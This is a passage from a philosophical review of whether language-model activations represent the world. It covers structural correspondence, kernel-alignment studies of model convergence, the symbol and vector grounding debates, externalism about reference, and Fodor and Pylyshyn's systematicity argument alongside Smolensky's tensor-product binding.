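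Irregularity therefore helps a great deal, but real correspondences are only approximate. If the cities form a slightly crooked square, seven rival matchings fit almost as well as the best one. If the points represent cities, a unique matching settles which point goes with which city. But it doesn't show that they represent cities, since four stars might have the same layout. Williams imagines that distances among points in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. However good the match, we wouldn't conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

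Researchers can at least measure how good a match chance would produce. Cowley and colleagues compared states for water words, such as "icy water", with states for temperatures, such as 1 °C, inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They calculated the difference between each pair of states within a set, then checked whether the pattern of similarities among these differences was the same in both sets. The rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they shuffled the labels, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share a state are similar whatever the labels. The match is well above chance, but by much less than a reader would think if they assumed a baseline of zero.

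### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea replies that a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two conditions. The first is that later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states. The hues of brain cells might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but this correspondence would fail the condition because nothing in the brain responds to hue. The second condition is that the system's success must depend on how well the relations among its states match the things in question. The correspondence with asteroids fails this condition, since a frog catches flies equally well wherever the asteroids are.

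For the square of cities, this reply picks out one of the eight matchings. If a model uses the first point to answer questions about Toronto, and the other three points for three other cities, only the matching that pairs each point with the city it is used for explains why the model's answers are right. A critic could object that use, rather than structure, now determines what each point represents. That is partly fair, because structure alone left eight candidates. But structure still explains why the model can work out a distance it was never given and why distorting the layout makes its answers worse, which a list of four separate detectors would not explain.

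Williams finds some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to the activation, which changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" made "Beijing" more likely. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector is at best part of how the models find capitals. Still, the results suggest that models sometimes rely on a relation between two activations, the step from country to capital, as well as on the individual activations.

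For the second condition, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then shifted the activations towards or away from the values that would match each city's true location. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and shifting them closer helped slightly.

This is the right sort of experiment, but Williams points out that it tested only one candidate structure. The model might instead exploit a match with the way place names occur together in text, which partly mirrors geography. The two structures sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the country's capital, "Canberra". An experimenter could make the activations fit either the geographical facts or the word pairings more closely, and see which change improves the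 model's performance more.

### The colour study

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether text-only models such as GPT-3 had learned a structure that a few examples could connect to the world. In the colour experiment, the prompt paired some colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The model then had to name colours that were not among the examples. Patel and Pavlick report that the model appeared to generalise to several concepts it had not been shown.

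The model could have memorized some of these codes, because many web pages list them next to colour names. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colour space, which gave each colour a new code but kept the relations among the colours. The model did about as well with the new codes, but much worse when Patel and Pavlick shuffled the codes among the colours, which destroyed those relations.

Memorisation can't easily explain the result for the rotated space, since web pages don't pair the names with those codes. The drop after shuffling suggests that the model extended the examples to new colours by using relations among the colour names that it had learned from text. This supports the claim that the model had a structure similar to that of colour space and could use it. But the study measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't identify the internal states involved.

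The rotation also bears on Newman's problem, because the true and rotated codes preserve the same relations, as the eight matchings of the square do. The model did about equally well with both codes, so its structure did not favour the true colours, and the examples in the prompt had to determine which colour went with which name. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model's state for "red" was about red before the prompt. Patel and Pavlick conclude only that text-only models may learn enough conceptual structure for people to ground them with little data.

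### Whether different models converge

Structural comparison also works between two models. Suppose three photographs produce the activations (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in one model, and (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) in another. Although the activations differ, if we multiply the matching numbers for each pair of photographs and add the products, we get the same results in both models: 0.8 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. This is because the second model's activations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees.

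The table of all these values is the model's kernel, and kernel alignment measures how similar two models' kernels are. One version, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole tables after adjusting for their averages, and gives 1 if the adjusted tables are proportional. Another, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, uses only the closest items. For each photograph, it finds the ten nearest others in each model and counts how many appear in both lists.

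Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used such measures in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that models are becoming more alike. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar kernels. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours tended to overlap with those of the vision models.

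*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. The paper suggests that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the ones that support many. It also acknowledges that models with different inputs may never match completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

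### Correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the models' width and depth. When a layer has many dimensions and researchers test few inputs, most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles in any model, so two kernels can look alike even if the models have nothing in common. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, whereas models with 24 and 32 layers give 768, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

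They correct the scores by repeating the whole comparison many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures. The score that only 5 per cent of these shuffled comparisons would exceed becomes the new zero, and perfect similarity stays at 1. If that threshold is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In their view, it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it.

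Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Both earlier studies used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1 per cent of the collection and could be quite unlike it. The overlap between a vision model and a language model in this collection was 0.135, so on average an item had between one and two of its ten neighbours in common across the two models. With 15 million pairs, the overlap fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but leaves little agreement about fine details. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours in the vision model might be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model might be captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, and pairs of models of the same kind kept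 agreeing in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both corrections in the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, so part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found is an effect of scale. They also show that correcting the highest score across all layers can remove the CKA trend. For the first LLaMA models, this correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of each model separately. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores still trended in the original direction across language models of different sizes.

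Whether models converge on the same overall geometry is therefore still open. These results are all consistent with some agreement between vision and language models about broad categories, but the evidence for agreement about finer details is much weaker. A representation of reality shared by different models would require agreement about both.

### Why alignment doesn't settle content

Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would leave open what the models represent. They accept that models may develop similar useful structures, but they object to the stronger claim that the models are recovering the structure of reality. To establish that claim, one would need to know what the states are about.

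The classifier that relies on snow illustrates the objection. If two teams trained such classifiers on similar photographs, both networks might contain a unit that fires on snow and leads to the label "wolf". The networks' kernels could match exactly, but we couldn't tell from that whether the units represent snow or wolves, or whether they misrepresent anything when the photograph shows a goat on snow.

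A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that a vision model and a language model have no inputs in common, so if they still organise things alike, the likely explanation is the world that produced both the pictures and the words. This makes it less plausible that the shared structure is a quirk of pixels or grammar. But a language model could inherit the structure from people's descriptions of the world and use it only to predict more descriptions. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the aligned states do in particular tasks, which returns to the question of how the models exploit the structure.

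Gröger and colleagues' proofs don't support Landau and Keren's report of them. The proofs concern similarity scores between two sets of activations. They show that comparisons between large models need a baseline, but not that a search for a wolf feature is more likely to find a false one in a larger model.

### Holism and sparse autoencoders

If a dot's content depends on its position among the other dots, moving any one of them could affect what the rest represent. This leads towards holism, the view that a state's content comes from its relations to all the others. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, if holism were true, learning a single word would change the content of everything a person thinks, and no two people would share a belief. Language models would face the same problem, because even a little extra training adjusts many of a model's weights at once.

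Churchland responded by replacing sameness of content with similarity. Two networks have similar concepts to the extent that the distances among their points are similar, and a small change to one network changes most of those distances only slightly. Kernel alignment is a measure of this kind. Fodor and Lepore thought that two systems can be judged similar only if something is already the same in both. In the experiments on alignment, the shared inputs meet this requirement. Researchers know which points to compare because both models received the same picture, or one received a picture and the other its caption. The researchers' understanding of the inputs therefore supplies some of the content.

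In a 2026 paper on holism, Jumbly Grindrod considers whether sparse autoencoders are evidence against it. They may appear to be, because an autoencoder's dictionary lists features separately, each with its own direction and label, and an engineer can strengthen the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge on its own. This looks more like atomism, the view that each state has its content independently of the others.

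The separate features in these dictionaries are compatible with holism about content. Dots on a map are separate, and a cartographer can erase one without touching the others, but what each dot represents still depends on how the dots are arranged. To count against holism, the dictionaries would have to show that a feature keeps its content when its relations to other features change, and a list of labeled directions doesn't show this.

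A list of features can also miss relations. Cowley and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by "boiling water" and "100 °C", and found no overlap between the 20 strongest features of each. Yet the two sets of states they belong to have partly matching arrangements. This counts against treating the autoencoders' features as a complete account of what the model encodes. It gives only limited support to holism, because the match involves two small groups of states and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the match.

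A moderate view, on which content depends on some relations but not all, fits the evidence better. A model's states for temperatures may get their content partly from their order, as its states for the days of the week do from their circular arrangement, without depending on its states for French or chess. Othello-GPT also fits this view, because researchers could change one disc in its representation of the board without noticeably disturbing the others. A strict holist could reply that the contents of all the other states shifted slightly, but would then have to explain what difference the shift made.

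## Whether language models represent the world or only text

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its causes, its function and its place among other features help narrow down its content, but they leave room for two readings. The feature might represent the bridge itself, or it might represent something about words, such as that "fog" and "San Francisco" are likely to appear soon. Williams and colleagues ask more generally whether language models represent real-world entities, or only the syntax of words and the patterns in which words occur together.

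Experiments can rule out the simplest version of the view that language models represent only text, which is that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge represents the bridge's name. The sentence "'Golden Gate Bridge' has 16 letters" contains the name but isn't about the bridge, while "the orange suspension bridge between San Francisco and Marin County" describes the bridge without naming it. A feature that activates on the description but not on the sentence about letters doesn't represent the name. The description is also text, though, so the feature might still represent a topic that people write about rather than the bridge itself.

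Whether a model's internal state represents the world or only text affects when it counts as wrong. Suppose that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but 70 per cent of the training texts that date the opening mistakenly say 1936, and one of the model's states leads it to answer "1936". That state is wrong if it represents when the bridge opened, but right if it represents what people usually write about the opening. The same ambiguity matters in safety work, because a feature labelled "false statement" might respond only to statements that writers usually call false. A monitor that relied on it would then miss the errors that most writers share.

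### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the term "intrinsic meaning" for meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Harnad's example is someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

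1. The system handles symbols only by their shapes.
2. The dictionary links symbols only to other symbols.
3. Links among symbols can't determine what any of them stands for in the world.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for people who already understand them.

Newman's problem supports the third premise, because a pattern of relations can fit many different sets of things. But the example is persuasive partly because the learner could never find out what the words mean. That is a separate point, since a word might refer to something even if the person using it couldn't work out what. The second premise is also true only of the text itself. The people who wrote the dictionary were describing real things, and their contact with those things affected what they wrote.

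Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The vectors aren't arbitrary, since words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the difficulty remains, because the vectors still seem to relate only to other vectors. They call this version the vector grounding problem.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument about language models in 2020. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, though it has never seen the things they discuss. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The argument runs as follows:

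1. The octopus has access only to form, meaning the signals and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language, which for Bender and Koller is what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal this relation.
4. So neither the octopus nor a language model that learns only from form can learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so this prediction looks wrong. But the argument doesn't depend on the prediction, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the change. Many people still have the intuition that the word "coconut" means nothing in itself when the octopus uses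 it.

The third premise is the weak point, because a system can learn from one kind of thing and represent another. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, compare the inference from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings" with the claim that people can represent only sounds because they learn language by hearing it. The comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but not that models represent objects such as coconuts. Futrell and Mahowald are mainly defending the view that models learn grammatical structure, and a child, unlike a model trained only on strings, can often see a coconut while hearing the word.

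### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate has run together five things that people call grounding. The examples here are adapted to a word such as "bridge":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | "Bridge" and actual bridges |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Bridge" and a stored image of one |
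| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words | "Bridge", "river" and "cross" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of a conversation | Checking which bridge the other person means |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Bridge" and a database of bridges |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. For instance, if a word is connected to a database entry about a bridge, we still have to explain what makes the entry about the bridge. The paper allows an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they support.

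Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. This seems more promising than connecting them to a database, because bridges cause the images that people form of them. But then the causal link with bridges connects the symbol to the world, and a system might have such a link without images. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts the emphasis on reference but gives relational grounding a larger role. When people use words to refer to things, they leave patterns in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. If so, a model's states could come to refer through relations among words, even if those relations aren't enough by themselves.

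### How training could connect a model to the world

The 2026 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. People who have seen the bridge write about it, and others learn from what they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. Language also preserves some of the world's structure. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

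The second condition is harder to meet, since pre-training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is therefore about the later stage in which developers tune a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains on the comparisons themselves. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and *p*₀ and *q*₀ are their values before tuning, its loss for one comparison is

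−ln σ(ln(p/p₀) − ln(q/q₀))

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the formula leaves out a constant that helps limit how far tuning changes the model. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for "1936" and 0.3 for "1937", and a rater who has checked the date prefers "1937". The loss starts at about 0.69 and falls to about 0.17 if tuning reverses the two probabilities. Tuning thus favours internal states that help the model give the true date. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such states acquire the function of carrying information about the bridge. They can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes.

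Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a procedure gives a model's states new standards of correctness is a separate question from how much it improves the model's answers. This seems right, but tuning can only give states a function in the areas it covers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument applies only where raters emphasised accuracy. A feature for an obscure bridge might have formed in pre-training and changed little since. The argument would then give an interpreter little reason to label the feature as representing the bridge.

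Their second argument, which they hold more tentatively, is that pre-training can sometimes give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. Each situation can be described in many ways. If a corpus expresses each of 1,000 facts in the same 50 ways, a model could memorise 50,000 sentences, or it could store 1,000 facts and 50 patterns. The second method requires storing far less, so training should favour it. Their example is Othello-GPT, which came to track the board because doing so helped it predict moves.

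They acknowledge that games are a special case, because fixed rules connect the moves to the board. Most writing is less closely connected to the facts, since what people write depends on what they believe. In the example of the bridge's date, the best prediction is a 70 per cent chance of "1936", and a model could make that prediction by representing what writers believe. The argument from pre-training is therefore stronger for subjects on which writers are nearly always right.

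### Reference through a community

Externalism about reference offers another argument that a model's words refer, one that doesn't depend on its internal states having the right functions. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his words "elm" and "beech" referred to different trees because other people in his community could tell them apart.

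Saul Kripke argued in 1970 that a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to the person who was given it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Gödel had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt, these people would be wrong about Gödel, but they would still be talking about him.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism about reference to language models in 2024. If ants happened to trace the name "Gödel" in the sand, the marks wouldn't refer to anyone, because they would have no connection with anyone's use of the name. A model's "Gödel" does have this connection, since the model learned the name from people who used it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the training text may be enough for a model's words to refer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a broader externalism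 about AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. They argue that philosophers should remove the details specific to human speakers from existing theories before applying those theories to machines.

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it for the same person as that speaker does. If a theory of reference cannot leave out this condition, a model's words refer only if the model has such intentions or something that can replace them.

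Putnam himself doubted that a machine could refer in this way. In 1981 he imagined a machine that could converse like a person but had no senses or limbs. It would go on talking about apples in the same way even if apples ceased to exist, and he thought its connection with apples through its programmers was too weak for reference. A language model with frozen weights and no outside sources of information is similar. But a prisoner who had read about the Golden Gate Bridge and received no news would also go on talking about it after it was demolished, and he would still be referring to it. So being cut off from changes in the world, at least for a time, doesn't prevent reference.

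### Why output words don't settle internal content

Even if externalists are right about a model's words, its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, a direction in its activation space, might not represent the bridge. The phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge because English speakers use it that way. No community uses the direction as a name, so it can't get its reference that way.

Suppose a program much simpler than a language model stores how often each word follows each other word in a collection of travel guides, and uses these counts to produce sentences. If a connection with earlier uses of a phrase is enough for reference, the program's phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge. But the function of the counts is to predict the next word, and nothing inside the program stands for a bridge.

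Grindrod uses this distinction to defend the view that models' outputs are meaningful. He argues that language depends on a system of words that already have meanings, so a model's sentences can be meaningful even if its internal states fail the conditions for mental content. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead try to show that internal states represent the world, and infer that the outputs these states cause are meaningful too. Goldstein and Levinstein also focus on activations, and ask whether these refer to objects and can be true or false.

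Interpreters who steer a model can easily overlook the distinction between representing the world and representing only text. Strengthening a feature associated with a bridge, for example, makes the model write about the bridge, but this shows only that the feature affects the topic. It doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge or only promotes certain words, because the model's output would refer to the bridge in either case.

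Newly invented names may provide better evidence. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that models sometimes use new names for new things, which is hard to explain if the words models produce get all their meaning from human text. If a model invents a nickname for a user's dog, no earlier use connects the nickname to the dog. Either something about the model determines what the name refers to, or the user's interpretation does.

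### The case against grounding

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that tuning connects a model to the world only indirectly, through human raters. A frog whose visual system failed to track flies went hungry, so selection depended on the flies themselves, whereas a model's states persist if they help produce answers that raters prefer. The loss function supports this objection because it is computed from the rater's choice and not the date, just as the wolf classifier's loss was computed from the labels and not the animals.

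Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a chain of causes can pass through people and still help to explain why a state persists. If raters usually check their facts, the facts explain which answers they prefer. This reply works when raters are reliable, but if they all share a mistake, tuning favours states that track their opinion. An interpreter could test for this by finding questions that raters tended to get wrong and checking whether the feature tracks the facts or the raters' opinion. Developers can sometimes do without raters, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes tests. That could give the model's states functions concerned with programs, but not with things like bridges.

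Cojocariu's deeper objection is that grounding begins in experience. A child has seen, heard and touched cats before she learns the word "cat", so she connects the word with experience she already has. A language model has only connections among words. Cojocariu adds that no evaluation conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language.

Many people will agree that the child has something the model lacks. But if grounding requires experience, it isn't the kind of grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss. They count edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex as having intrinsic meaning, although the cells don't understand edges, and they say that having grounded states doesn't mean that a model understands. The argument about evaluation also seems too strong, because researchers can examine a model's training history and change its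 activations as well as talk to it.

Harnad accepts that people can learn a word from a description, but only if they have already grounded enough other words directly. Someone who knows horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" this way. On this view, the comparison between language models and people who learn about uranium from books fails, because those people have seen and handled many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from these people because it depends completely on others' contact with the world. The dispute is over whether every chain of descriptions must end in the learner's own sensory experience or can end in someone else's.

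Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers adjust the controller until it works, so its states, like the model's, seem to have been selected for guiding successful behaviour. One answer is that the controller has simple representations too, which fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that intrinsic meaning doesn't require complex abilities. But if so, the claim that models represent the world is much less striking.

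Harnad asks how a system's symbols connect to something that isn't a symbol. Wu separates this from the question of how representation begins. Wu would therefore want evidence that the model uses the bridge feature as a representation of the bridge, not only evidence that the two are connected.

### Images, robots and tools

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and Templeton and colleagues reported that its Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates on photographs of the bridge. This is evidence that the feature represents more than a topic in text. It isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to treat a photograph as a sign of the words that usually accompany it.

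For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are enough for referential grounding. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. They doubt that this task gives CLIP's states functions concerned with anything beyond those pairs. Models such as Flamingo attach an image system to a language model whose weights stay frozen. The language model can keep whatever grounding it already had, but the connection doesn't add any.

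They make the same argument about robots. In SayCan (2022), a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so its states gain no new functions. By contrast, the developers of RT-2 (2023) trained a vision-language model to produce the robot's actions. A state that helps the robot pick up a cup can then persist because it carries information about the cup. Their 2026 post gives Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as recent examples of models whose training connects perception, action and success.

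Tools complicate the question of whether a model represents the world. Suppose a model plans a journey by checking a traffic website, and changes the route when the site lists the Golden Gate Bridge as closed. Its activations depend on the bridge's current condition, which partly answers Putnam's worry about a machine cut off from the world. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, checking the website doesn't by itself give the model's internal states a new function. Training the model on whether its routes get people across the bay could give them one.

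It may also be unclear whether the representation in such a system belongs to the underlying model, a planning component, or the whole loop of model, memory and tools. An interpreter who examines only the model's activations might conclude that the system doesn't represent the closure, when it has stored that information in a file and consults the file before choosing a route.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that what models represent may not match human concepts. The bridge feature might track a condition that has no name in English but was useful in training and usually holds when a text or photograph is about the bridge. Both "the bridge" and "words about the bridge" would then be approximate labels, and an interpreter could find where they fail by looking for inputs that activate the feature but fit neither label.

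## How a network combines representations into structured wholes

An interpreter who finds active features for John, Mary and loving can't tell whether the text is about John loving Mary or Mary loving John. The two thoughts have the same parts and differ only in how those parts are combined, so a list of active features is not yet a thought, even if every label is correct. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network has to represent which thing has which role, as well as which things are present. The problem also arises in arithmetic, where 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 contain the same symbols but have different values.

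### The argument from systematicity

The binding problem is central to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known philosophical attack on neural networks as models of the mind. The paper starts from the observation that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property called systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book, unlike any native speaker, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

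Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too, even in animals without language. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part contributes about the same meaning to both (this is called compositionality).
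3. So mental representations have a syntax, as sentences do.
4. The nodes of a neural network excite and inhibit one another, but they have no syntax.
5. So the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought.

The third step is the language of thought hypothesis, the view that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in a mental code. Syntax would also help explain reasoning. A symbol system can infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" by a rule that applies to any two sentences joined by "and". A network with one node for the whole sentence and another for its second half has to learn the link between them, and could do so without learning any other links.

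A network could represent who loves whom with more specific features, such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "John as lover" and "John as loved" would then have nothing in common except our labels, which would not explain why anyone who has one also has the other. Such features also fail to distinguish some longer sentences. The features "John as agent", "loves", "Mary as patient", "Bill as agent", "hates" and "Sally as patient" fit both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Features specific enough to separate these would be almost as numerous as sentences.

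Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that engineers could build a symbol system out of network units, but they think the network would then be only the hardware, which psychologists could ignore. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts this as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought isn't an alternative to a language of thought.

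The fourth step is the weakest. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks. Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a conventional program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both sides therefore have to explain why a system has the particular parts and rules that make it systematic.

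### Binding with tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the most developed reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which showed how a network could represent structure without setting aside a separate group of units for each role.

Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for Mary is (3, 1). We can leave out "loves", which would contribute the same amount to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Adding the two vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

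Smolensky gives each role a vector as well, such as (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. He calls the things that occupy the roles fillers. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written ⊗, contains every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second:

John ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary ⊗ loved = (3, −3, 1, −1)

The sum of these two products represents "John loves Mary". Swapping the roles gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 2, −2), whose sum represents "Mary loves John".

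| Sentence | Plain addition | Tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

A later layer can recover the lover by taking the dot product of each half of the vector with the lover's role vector and dividing by two, because the role vector's squared length is 2. For "John loves Mary" this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for John. Using the other role vector gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the vector for Mary.

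Binding by products answers the objection to treating "John as lover" as a basic feature, because the same vector for John contributes to both sentences. Roles can also be products themselves, such as "lover in the first clause", which distinguishes the sentences about Bill and Sally. But the products are large. Binding a filler of 1,000 numbers to a role of 1,000 numbers takes a million numbers, unless the network compresses the result.

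Smolensky denied that such a network would merely implement a symbol system. He wanted it to process whole vectors in parallel, weighing many soft constraints at once. He thought a network that just executed symbolic rules would be as brittle as conventional AI programs. In his view, symbolic descriptions of the network are useful but only approximate its processing.

Fodor and his allies replied that a genuine part must be present whenever the whole is, as the word "Mary" is present whenever someone writes "John loves Mary". None of the numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) belongs to John alone. They argued that a part that can merely be recovered from the whole can't cause anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution didn't work. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended it as a way to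 explain systematicity without a classical architecture.

The causal objection seems weak, because recovering John from the vector takes only weighted sums, which neurons compute in a single step. Later layers can therefore respond to the fact that John is the lover. A better reason for doubt in 1990 was that tensor products were a proposal for designing networks, and nobody knew whether networks would learn anything like them.

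### Early tests of learned structure

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni based an experiment on the argument from systematicity. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were almost perfect on new commands chosen at random. In another test, the training commands included many combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but included "jump" only on its own. The best network then got only about 1 per cent of the new commands with "jump" right.

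In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages to give it practice in working out new words from a few examples and combining them. On a test with made-up words, it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80 per cent right. It also handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly, but it failed on outputs longer than those in its training. The result showed that a standard network can learn to be systematic in some ways, but not that ordinary training is enough to teach it this.

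In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt looked for binding inside language models. To process the statement that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to link each person to the right country. They found that models add matching tags to the activations for Alice and France, and different matching tags to those for Bob and Thailand. When they swapped the tags, the models gave the wrong countries. The tags show that two things belong together, but not how they are related.

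### Changing places in a family tree

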